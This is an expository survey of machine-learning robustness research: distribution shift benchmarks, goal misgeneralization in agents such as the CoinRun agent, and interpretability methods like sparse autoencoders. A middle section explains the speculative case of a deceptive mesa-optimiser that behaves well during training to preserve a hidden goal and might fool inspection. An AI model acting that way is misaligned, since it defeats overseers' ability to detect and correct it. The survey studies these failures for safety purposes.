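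Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains. The best special method, which matches simple statistics of the activations across domains, averaged 67.2%. IRM averaged 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They credit a larger network, careful choice of settings, and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images), but say that rival methods might also improve with the same care.

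Choosing the settings was a large part of the problem. Developers normally pick the settings that work best on held-out data, but they have no such data for an unseen domain. When the researchers chose settings using held-out images from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% on the coloured digits, averaged over all three environments, and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When they used images from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So IRM could avoid the shortcut, but only if the developer already had labelled examples from the new domain.

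The pattern held two years later, when *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reported average accuracies on five of the datasets of 63.3% for ordinary training, 61.6% for IRM and 60.9% for group DRO. It also noted that each of these datasets has only four or six domains, too few to compare methods meaningfully on the worst ones. Group DRO's weak result is consistent with its success on Waterbirds, where the worst group was rare in training but still present.

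### How much accuracy ordinary networks lose

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, applies 15 kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. ResNet-50, a standard network, classifies about 76% of the clean photographs correctly and about 39% of the distorted ones. Because the distortions are artificial, researchers know exactly what changed, but the drop in accuracy may not predict the drop under natural shifts.

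In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a new test set that matched the original. They collected 10,000 photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the original source, and paid online workers to check them using the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for nearly all the models they tested. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

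One possible explanation was that years of competition had tuned the models to the old test images. But then the newest models should have lost most, and they lost slightly less than the older ones. The ranking hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

The choice of photographs mattered more. Recht and colleagues made three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images. Accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher than on the original test set when they used the images that the most workers had matched to their label. It was about 12 points lower on the set meant to copy the original most closely.

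That copy was probably harder than intended. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Logan Engstrom and others, 2020) pointed out that the share of workers who select an image is a noisy measurement when only about ten of them see it, so some images qualify by luck. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of the drop unexplained. The retest is therefore better evidence that old test scores rank models correctly than that models lose 12 points on a faithful copy of a test.

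Accuracy falls further under shifts that nobody designed. WILDS, a benchmark that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and others released in 2020, uses data from different hospitals, countries, wildlife cameras and other natural sources. In one task, networks trained to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals averaged 93.2% accuracy on new images from those hospitals and 70.3% on images from another hospital, with large differences between training runs. Training methods meant to close such gaps did not do so reliably. Zhao concludes from DomainBed and WILDS that the choice of settings and the coverage of the data can matter as much as the algorithm.

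### Why broad pretraining did better

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was much more robust than earlier image classifiers. It has one network for images and one for text. OpenAI trained both on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so that an image and its caption would produce similar activations. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with descriptions such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the closest match. It needs no labelled examples from ImageNet.

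Alec Radford and others (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared CLIP with an ordinary network that was equally accurate on ImageNet:

| Test images | Ordinary network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Recht and colleagues' new photographs | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
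| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

Training a classifier on CLIP's activations for ImageNet's labelled examples raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy on the other datasets. The extra accuracy apparently came from cues specific to ImageNet.

CLIP differed from ordinary networks in several ways, any of which might have made it robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Alex Fang and others (2022) tested five possible causes: the amount of data, its diversity, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the loss function. In one experiment they recovered the original Flickr captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs and trained a model on only those photographs and captions, using CLIP's loss function. The model was no more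 robust than ordinary networks. They concluded that diverse data was the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

Diverse data can help in two ways. It can prevent shortcuts, because a network that has seen cows on beaches, in barns and in cartoons cannot rely on grass to recognize them. It can also include the domain that the test treats as unfamiliar. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Prasanna Mayilvahanan and others, 2024) separated these two effects by training CLIP models on a large web collection with drawings, paintings and other renditions removed. These models did much worse on renditions, so a good part of CLIP's apparent robustness came from having seen similar images. This hardly matters to a developer who wants a working product, but, as with detectors built on large pretrained models, it makes good results weaker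 evidence of how the model will handle inputs that are new to it.

### Strong models still lose accuracy in 2026

Robots are a hard test because no collection of robot data is nearly as large as the web. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and many recent systems succeed at almost all of them. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) changed the tasks in 42 ways and tested 17 systems. Twenty-two changes were in place from the start, such as a different camera position, and 20 happened while the robot was working, such as someone moving the object.

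Success rates on the unchanged tasks ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Changes made at the start lowered them by 25 to 42 percentage points, and changes made midway lowered them by 17 to 33. The two systems designed for robustness lost 33 and 35 points from changes made at the start, more than several other systems did. Scores on the unchanged tasks also predicted performance after a change less reliably than the original scores did in the ImageNet retest. For example, changes made midway lowered one system's success rate from 97.8% to 70.1% and another's from 93.3% to 73.8%.

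Some failures seemed to come from shortcuts. Robots reached for where an object usually stood even after researchers had moved it, and made nearly the same movements when given a meaningless instruction. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that this behaviour does not prove that the systems had memorised the tasks.

Models that predict how road users will move have similar problems. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) took about 45,000 traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo and held out for testing the 15% with the most background road users, who did not affect what the self-driving car did. They then deleted these road users from the test scenes. Ideally, this would not affect predictions for the car. But for four widely used models, the distance between the true final position and the closest of six predictions was 21% to 27% greater than on ordinary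 scenes. When the test scenes were chosen at random, the difference was about 1% or less.

Not all of that increase comes from the deletion. A simple comparison model that receives no information about other road users did 12% worse on the same scenes, so busy scenes seem harder to predict in any case. The rest of the increase suggests that the four models relied partly on road users that should not have mattered.

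The methods of 2019 are also difficult to apply to the largest models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, note that invariant training needs labelled environments and robust optimisation needs a set of possible shifts fixed in advance, but people use general-purpose models for tasks that nobody can list beforehand. Developers often do not disclose the training data, so outsiders cannot be sure which inputs are new to a model. Wang and colleagues argue that adjusting a model's weights cannot supply a fact that appeared after training unless the new training data contain it. They want systems to recognise such cases and look up information, use a tool or ask a person.

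## 2019 to 2022: systems that stay competent but pursue the wrong goal

A classifier that meets an unfamiliar image usually just mislabels it. A system that acts can also fail by keeping all its skills but using them for something its developers never intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed the difference with a single agent, which earned points by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training, another player that knew the order led the way at first. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they brought in a player that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered around every obstacle to follow it. It kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses and would have scored about zero by doing nothing.

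Researchers call the first failure capability misgeneralisation and the second goal misgeneralisation. Fixing one can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring those results. Better predictions make the agent more competent, but if its scoring is wrong, they also make it better at achieving the wrong goal.

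### The argument from 2019

The theory came before the experiments. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well. The network it produces may also be an optimiser, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one that guided training.

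Their argument starts with the claim that training will sometimes produce such networks, because search copes well with variety. In their simplified model, the total optimisation available for each situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

where P is the optimisation that training can do, N is the number of situations that need different behaviour, x is how much the network does itself each time, and f(x) is what it costs training to build that ability. Suppose P is 1,000 and a network that can do 10 units costs 200. With 10 situations, a network that does no searching gets 100 units per situation and one that searches gets 90. With 1,000 situations, the figures are 1 and 10.8.

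This step was conjecture in 2019, but there is now some evidence for it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found signs of search in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly reverse-engineered a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without being programmed to plan. The network stores its future moves in particular groups of activations, called channels. It extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and cuts back those that hit obstacles. When the researchers erased what the 59 route channels had stored from one step to the next, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did this to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen route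 channels. So ordinary training can produce a planner, although this one was planning for the intended goal.

The next step is a fact about how training works. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise

the training objective, scored on the behaviour of network θ

If the network is a mesa-optimiser, its behaviour comes from maximising its own objective, which training never scores directly. Training can therefore distinguish between two objectives only if they lead to different behaviour.

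Training rewards often fit more than one goal. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But an agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight both press as often as they can, so they behave the same way in training. Such goals can be told apart only in a new situation, such as a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

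No experiment is needed to show that a system could competently pursue the wrong goal, but the claim that training would often favour such a goal was a conjecture. Hubinger and colleagues expected stand-ins for the real objective to have an advantage because they are simpler and need less computation. For example, evolution selected people for reproducing, but a child avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts, without working out that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later.

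The most speculative step is deception. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs, and training can change its weights only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training corrects its objective and it reaches B once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B three times. To deceive in this way, the agent needs an objective that extends beyond a single run, some knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that training will end. Hubinger and colleagues had no example of such a system and described their work as "still only speculative".

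### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

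The agent picked up many coins anyway, because they lay in its path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent scored almost the same as before, which is better evidence that it wasn't pursuing the coin.

The agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end. To test which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. However, the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a coin's presence did not significantly change them. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

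In another game, the agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When it was tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

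An agent can competently pursue the wrong goal even if its environment doesn't change. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step games in which it collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. In 200-step games, it destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step games did not have this problem, having encountered situations without monsters during training.

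### How much variety is enough

More varied training levels usually help. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the failure. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent that had seen coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze kept using location as a cue until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training.

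Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training may still produce an agent with the wrong goal when only a few levels distinguish that goal from the right one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. An agent with the wrong goal can then lose at most 0.01 from its average score, so training that stops at any agent within 0.01 of the best possible average may stop at that one. In their experiments, ordinary training needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10% of the total in two kinds of maze, and about 1% in a third, to produce agents that pursued the right goal.

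They recommend training on the levels with the most regret, which is

regret = best possible score on a level − the agent's score on it

An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels without anyone having to identify the wrong goal. If training brings the highest regret on any level down to ε, the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible on every mixture of those levels. In a maze, regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were informative, while ordinary training needed 10%. In the game with keys and chests, however, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own attempts. The guarantee covers only levels that the developers can generate and score correctly, so someone still has to think of moving the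 cheese, or at least build a generator that can move it.

### Toy agents, shortcuts and the word "goal"

Shah and colleagues admit that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the results are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. Two of their five main examples came from systems that other researchers had built for other purposes, and one of those, the language model InstructGPT, is doubtful. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, perhaps because it had learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the training signal itself may have been at fault.

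Large language models can fail in this way too, not only small agents in mazes. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples, each a sum with two unknowns whose values it had to ask for. When they gave it 6 + 2, it still asked "What's 6?" before answering. The mistake was harmless, but it shows that the problem doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Later researchers found more worrying cases, in which training language models on a narrow task made them misbehave much more widely.

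Another objection is that this is ordinary shortcut learning, which seems right as an account of the cause. Shah and colleagues themselves count a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture as a case of goal misgeneralisation, and more varied data helps with both problems. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say the difference is that in goal misgeneralisation the shortcut replaces the reward, not just a rule for choosing actions. An agent following a rule such as "jump here, then run" gets stuck when the obstacles move. An agent with a shortcut reward can do more damage because it can find its way around new obstacles to the wrong place.

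It is also debatable whether these agents have goals at all. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on the answer, since it requires only that the system looks as if it is performing some other task well and could quickly learn to do the intended one. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares how probable the agent's movements would be if it were pursuing some simple reward with how probable they would be if it were following a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. On a small grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability that routes to the wrong place were goal-directed, and about 7% for routes that mostly wandered at random. But the researchers had constructed these routes themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

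Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested trained agents. They taught 108 agents to find one or two coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them every pairing of 24 objects, 276 in all. If an agent has consistent preferences, each object should have a score such that

probability of choosing A over B = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training had required the agents to be so consistent. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target. "Goal" is therefore a useful description of what these agents do, even in situations they have never met. It does not follow that they contain an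 explicit objective and search for ways to achieve it, and Langosco and colleagues say that their own experiments did not show this.

### Why detectors miss it, and what looking inside could add

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun to test whether an agent could avoid the problem by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent handed control to an expert whenever it was unusually unsure which action to take. It rarely asked for help when it came to the misplaced coin, and asked mostly at the far wall, after it had already run past the coin. This worked better than never asking, but worse than asking at random moments. Using a separate anomaly detector to decide when to ask worked only about as well as asking at random.

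The coin is a few pixels on a screen of familiar scenery, so the image looks ordinary. The coin also makes no difference to an agent that is heading right, so the agent has no reason to be uncertain. Trinh and colleagues then trained two helpers on the test levels themselves to find out how well a method could do. The helper that received the screen image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the agent's activations asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). The activations apparently contained no information about the coin, so no method that relied on them could have detected that it had moved.

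Shah and colleagues suggest using an ensemble of models and consulting a person when the models disagree, but this may not help either. The failures in Langosco and colleagues' experiments recurred across repeated training runs, so the agents in a CoinRun ensemble would probably all run to the right.

All these methods check whether an input is unusual or whether the system is unsure what to do, so they don't reveal what the system is trying to achieve. A deceptive system of the kind Hubinger and colleagues imagined would be even harder to catch, because it would behave correctly on every test until it had an opportunity not to. They concluded that researchers needed ways to tell from a network's internals whether it is optimising something and, if so, what. Shah and colleagues similarly hoped that interpretability would let developers select models that produce good outputs for good reasons.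 Both groups warned that a deceptive system might also learn to fool the inspection.

The researchers already suspected what the CoinRun agent had learned, so they could test that suspicion with an invisible coin and a permeable wall, without inspecting the agent's internals. Their saliency maps were less informative, showing only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin. Inspecting a system's internals is most valuable when nobody knows which feature of the environment to change, or when the system might behave differently in a test.

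Detecting that a system has learned the wrong goal can be easy if the system is small enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose whole policy is a readable decision tree, and uses one such tree to detect goal misgeneralisation on a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner during training. Turning an already trained network into such a tree often loses too much information. The Sokoban network was harder to read. Taufeeque and colleagues could see in its activations where it was going to push each box, but 21 of its 96 channels remained hard to interpret.

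## 2020 to 2026: reverse-engineering what a network computes

Taufeeque and colleagues' work on the Sokoban network is an example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network. A probe can show that a network represents a property, but a mechanistic explanation also has to identify which parts of the network produce that information and which parts use it. Researchers hope mechanistic interpretability will help them detect and control dangerous behaviour, but Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that ordinary testing misses.

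### Circuits in an image model

Much of the early work was on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI argued that many of its neurons respond to features people can recognise, and that the weights between neurons form circuits people can understand. For example, neurons that detect circles combine curves, and neurons that detect dog heads combine eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

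In one circuit, a neuron that detects cars receives input from neurons that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights between two neurons form a small grid, with one weight for each nearby position in the image, so researchers can see how each part's effect depends on its position. Windows raise the car neuron's activation near the top of the grid and lower it near the bottom, and wheels do the opposite. An upside-down car should therefore activate the neuron less, which researchers can test.

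But many neurons in InceptionV1 were polysemantic, meaning they responded to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a neuron like this feeds into another, nobody can tell from the weight between them whether the connection carries information about cats, cars or both.

### A circuit in a language model

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer reads these numbers and adds its output to them. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers, which contain the neurons, then process each token's numbers separately.

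The best-studied circuit in these models continues repeated patterns. Suppose a story mentions an invented character called Marta Quill, and "Marta" appears again a page later. Even if the name never appeared in its training data, the model can predict "Quill" by using two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token's numbers, so the numbers for "Quill" now include the fact that "Marta" came before it. The later head, called an induction head, then searches for an earlier token that followed "Marta". It computes a query q from the current token and a key k from each earlier one, and softmax turns the products q·k into shares of attention. If q·k is 6 for "Quill" and 0 for each of 50 other tokens, "Quill" gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 50) = 403 / 453, or 89% of the attention. The induction head then copies "Quill", which raises its score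 as the next token.

Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic tested whether models depend on this circuit in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how much it gains from what it has already read. In small models, switching off the induction heads removed most of this gain. One-layer models cannot normally form the circuit, because its two heads have to work one after the other, and these models never showed the sudden improvement that larger ones show early in training. When the researchers built information about the previous token into the keys, one-layer models showed the improvement too. For large models, they found only a correlation, with induction heads appearing at the same time as the improvement.

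Switching off part of a network can also be a misleading test of what that part does. Kevin Wang and others, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found 26 attention heads that together reproduced 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". But when they switched off the heads that copy the name, other heads took over much of the copying.

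### More features than neurons

*Zoom In* suggested an explanation for polysemantic neurons, called superposition: a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Take two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and three features with the directions

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer measures each feature with a ReLU neuron (negative totals become zero) whose weights are the numbers in that feature's direction.

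| Features present | Neuron activations | A as measured | B as measured | C as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The network makes mistakes only when two or more features occur together. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, that happens in about 0.03% of inputs, so adding a third feature causes few mistakes. In 2022 Anthropic trained tiny networks that learned arrangements like this when features were rare, but stored only as many features as they had neurons when features were common.

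If superposition is common, reading one neuron at a time will not work. The first neuron above responds positively to feature A and negatively to features B and C, so a researcher who looks only at that neuron cannot tell B from C.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo superposition. An encoder turns the original network's activations h into a list f, which says how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

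f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The list is usually many times longer than h, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours explanations that use few features, and λ sets its weight. Developers usually fix the length of every column at one, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

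The three directions above show why the penalty is needed. They add up to zero, so the strengths (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) both rebuild the activations (0.5, 0.87) exactly. The penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so the loss is lower for the explanation that uses only A and B.

Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for. Researchers then work out what each feature means, usually by reading the passages that activate it most.

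### Scaling up in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. A rater scored neurons and SAE features from 0 to 14 on how interpretable they were. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form a hypothesis about it.

The following May, Anthropic published SAEs with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that people were using for real work. These included features for the Golden Gate Bridge, coding errors, deception and bioweapons (Lee, 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*). Anthropic also released a version of the chatbot with the bridge feature added to its representation of every word, and it mentioned the bridge in every answer. This showed that the feature could change the model's behaviour, although the feature was far stronger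 than it is in normal use.

The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them, and about 65% of its 34 million features never activated. In June 2024 OpenAI published an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. When the researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation. The reconstructions were therefore missing a lot of information that GPT-4 uses.

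### Tracing a single answer

An SAE lists the features that are active at one point in a network but does not show how they produce an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for drawing attribution graphs, which trace the influence of features on one another for a single prompt. The researchers first trained a replacement for the MLP layers, made of features that people can interpret more easily than neurons. They then held the attention patterns fixed, so that each feature's direct effect on a later one was simply

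effect = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

They removed the weakest connections and grouped similar features by hand. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" led to features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked out the state first, and had not just memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

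The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small part of the computation. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time, so each graph included error terms that made up the difference but that nobody could interpret. The graphs also left out how the attention patterns were computed, because the method held them fixed. For Marta Quill, a graph would show that information from the first "Quill" affected the prediction, but not why the induction head attended to it, which is the most interesting step.

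### What went wrong with the features

The features turned out to be less well defined than they had seemed. One problem is splitting, where a larger SAE divides one feature into several. In the one-layer model, a small SAE had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and a larger SAE had three. The extra detail is not an error, but it means that the list of features depends partly on the size of the SAE the researcher chooses.

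A more serious problem is absorption, which David Chanin and others described in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They found features that seemed to detect a word's first letter but failed to activate on certain words, because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents "starts with L" and "lion" as two perpendicular directions, and the word "lion" activates both with strength 1. An SAE that activates a separate feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. If its "lion" feature instead points diagonally between the two directions, that feature alone can rebuild the same activations at strength 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "starts with L" feature that stays off for "lion". If this happened to a feature for deception, it could stay off for one kind of deception, and a person monitoring it would have no warning of this gap.

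The features an SAE finds also change between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The SAEs shared only about 30% of their features. If the features were the units the network computes with, each run should find mostly the same ones.

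Like some saliency maps before them, SAEs failed a version of the randomisation test. When researchers trained SAEs on language models with random weights, common measures of interpretability often could not distinguish the resulting features from those of trained models. Text has a lot of structure, and a random network preserves some of it, so an interpretable feature may reflect the text more than what the network has learned.

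### A practical test against simple probes

None of this would matter much to a developer if SAEs worked well in practice. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect users with harmful intentions. The test included data unlike the training examples, such as unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

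Linear probes on the original activations were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples. Classifiers that combined about 20 features could fit them and did well on similar data, but were clearly worse on unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded useful information. The DeepMind team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

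Their task favoured probes because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. The result was still disappointing because researchers had hoped that a detector built from meaningful features would cope better with distribution shift than one that might rely on accidental cues. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated rap from Stanford that makes fun of the field, notes that SAEs also did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a test of finding concepts in a model and using them to control its output. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, attempts to use SAEs for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

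### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers disagreed about what to do next. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind said their team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They recommended starting from a problem that matters for safety, choosing a task on which progress can be measured, and trying the simplest method first. They thought researchers who aim at understanding in general can easily fool themselves, because a convincing story about a feature may be wrong, and without a measurable task nothing forces them to find out. They also argued that partial understanding is often enough, and that full reverse-engineering had made too little progress to count on before very powerful systems arrive.

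Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month. He compared it to debugging a program. A programmer who knows why a program failed can fix the cause and predict where else it will fail, whereas trying changes until the symptom disappears may leave the cause in place. He thought a real understanding of mechanisms was more likely to carry over to future systems than methods tuned on current ones. He also thought ambitious research could measure its progress by whether researchers found simpler circuits that still accounted for the model's behaviour.

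The two sides agree on many of the facts, including the weaknesses of SAEs, but differ over which risk is worse. One risk is that a tool chosen because it does well on a known problem may fail on a problem nobody has thought of, such as a system that hides its goal in a way that no training example contains. The other is that a complete explanation may arrive too late to be useful, after the systems it was meant to make safe. The measurable tasks are also only stand-ins for the real danger, so good results on them may not carry over to it.

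### Networks built to be readable

Gao and others tried to avoid the difficulty by training networks that are easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), they trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which made it harder for training to spread a computation across many neurons.

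For each of several simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was replaced with its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with similar overall performance. One circuit determines whether a quotation ends with a single or double quotation mark. Two neurons in the first layer process the opening mark: one signals that a quotation mark is present, and the other signals its type. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it sets the type of closing mark. The circuit still worked when the researchers deleted the rest of the network, and the network failed at the task when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

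Such models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so nobody could build a leading model this way. But the work shows that a network can learn circuits small enough to understand fully, at least for simple tasks. This resembles Rudin's proposal to use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones, except that here the readable model needs much more computation.

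### Were the neurons readable all along?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons, which the field had largely given up on. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely in terms of its own MLP neurons as in terms of SAE features. They used this to trace circuits without training a second network. Open Philanthropy had interviewed one of the co-authors, Jacob Steinhardt, about transparency in 2015.

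The strongest claim came in October 2026 from Cammarata, who had helped to write *Zoom In* and now worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. He looked again at the images that activated the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects V shapes, which cat faces and the fronts of cars both contain. Hindustan Times reported that the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to the rounder face of a dobermann. *Zoom In* had also described a car feature that seemed to be hidden among dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no second published example.

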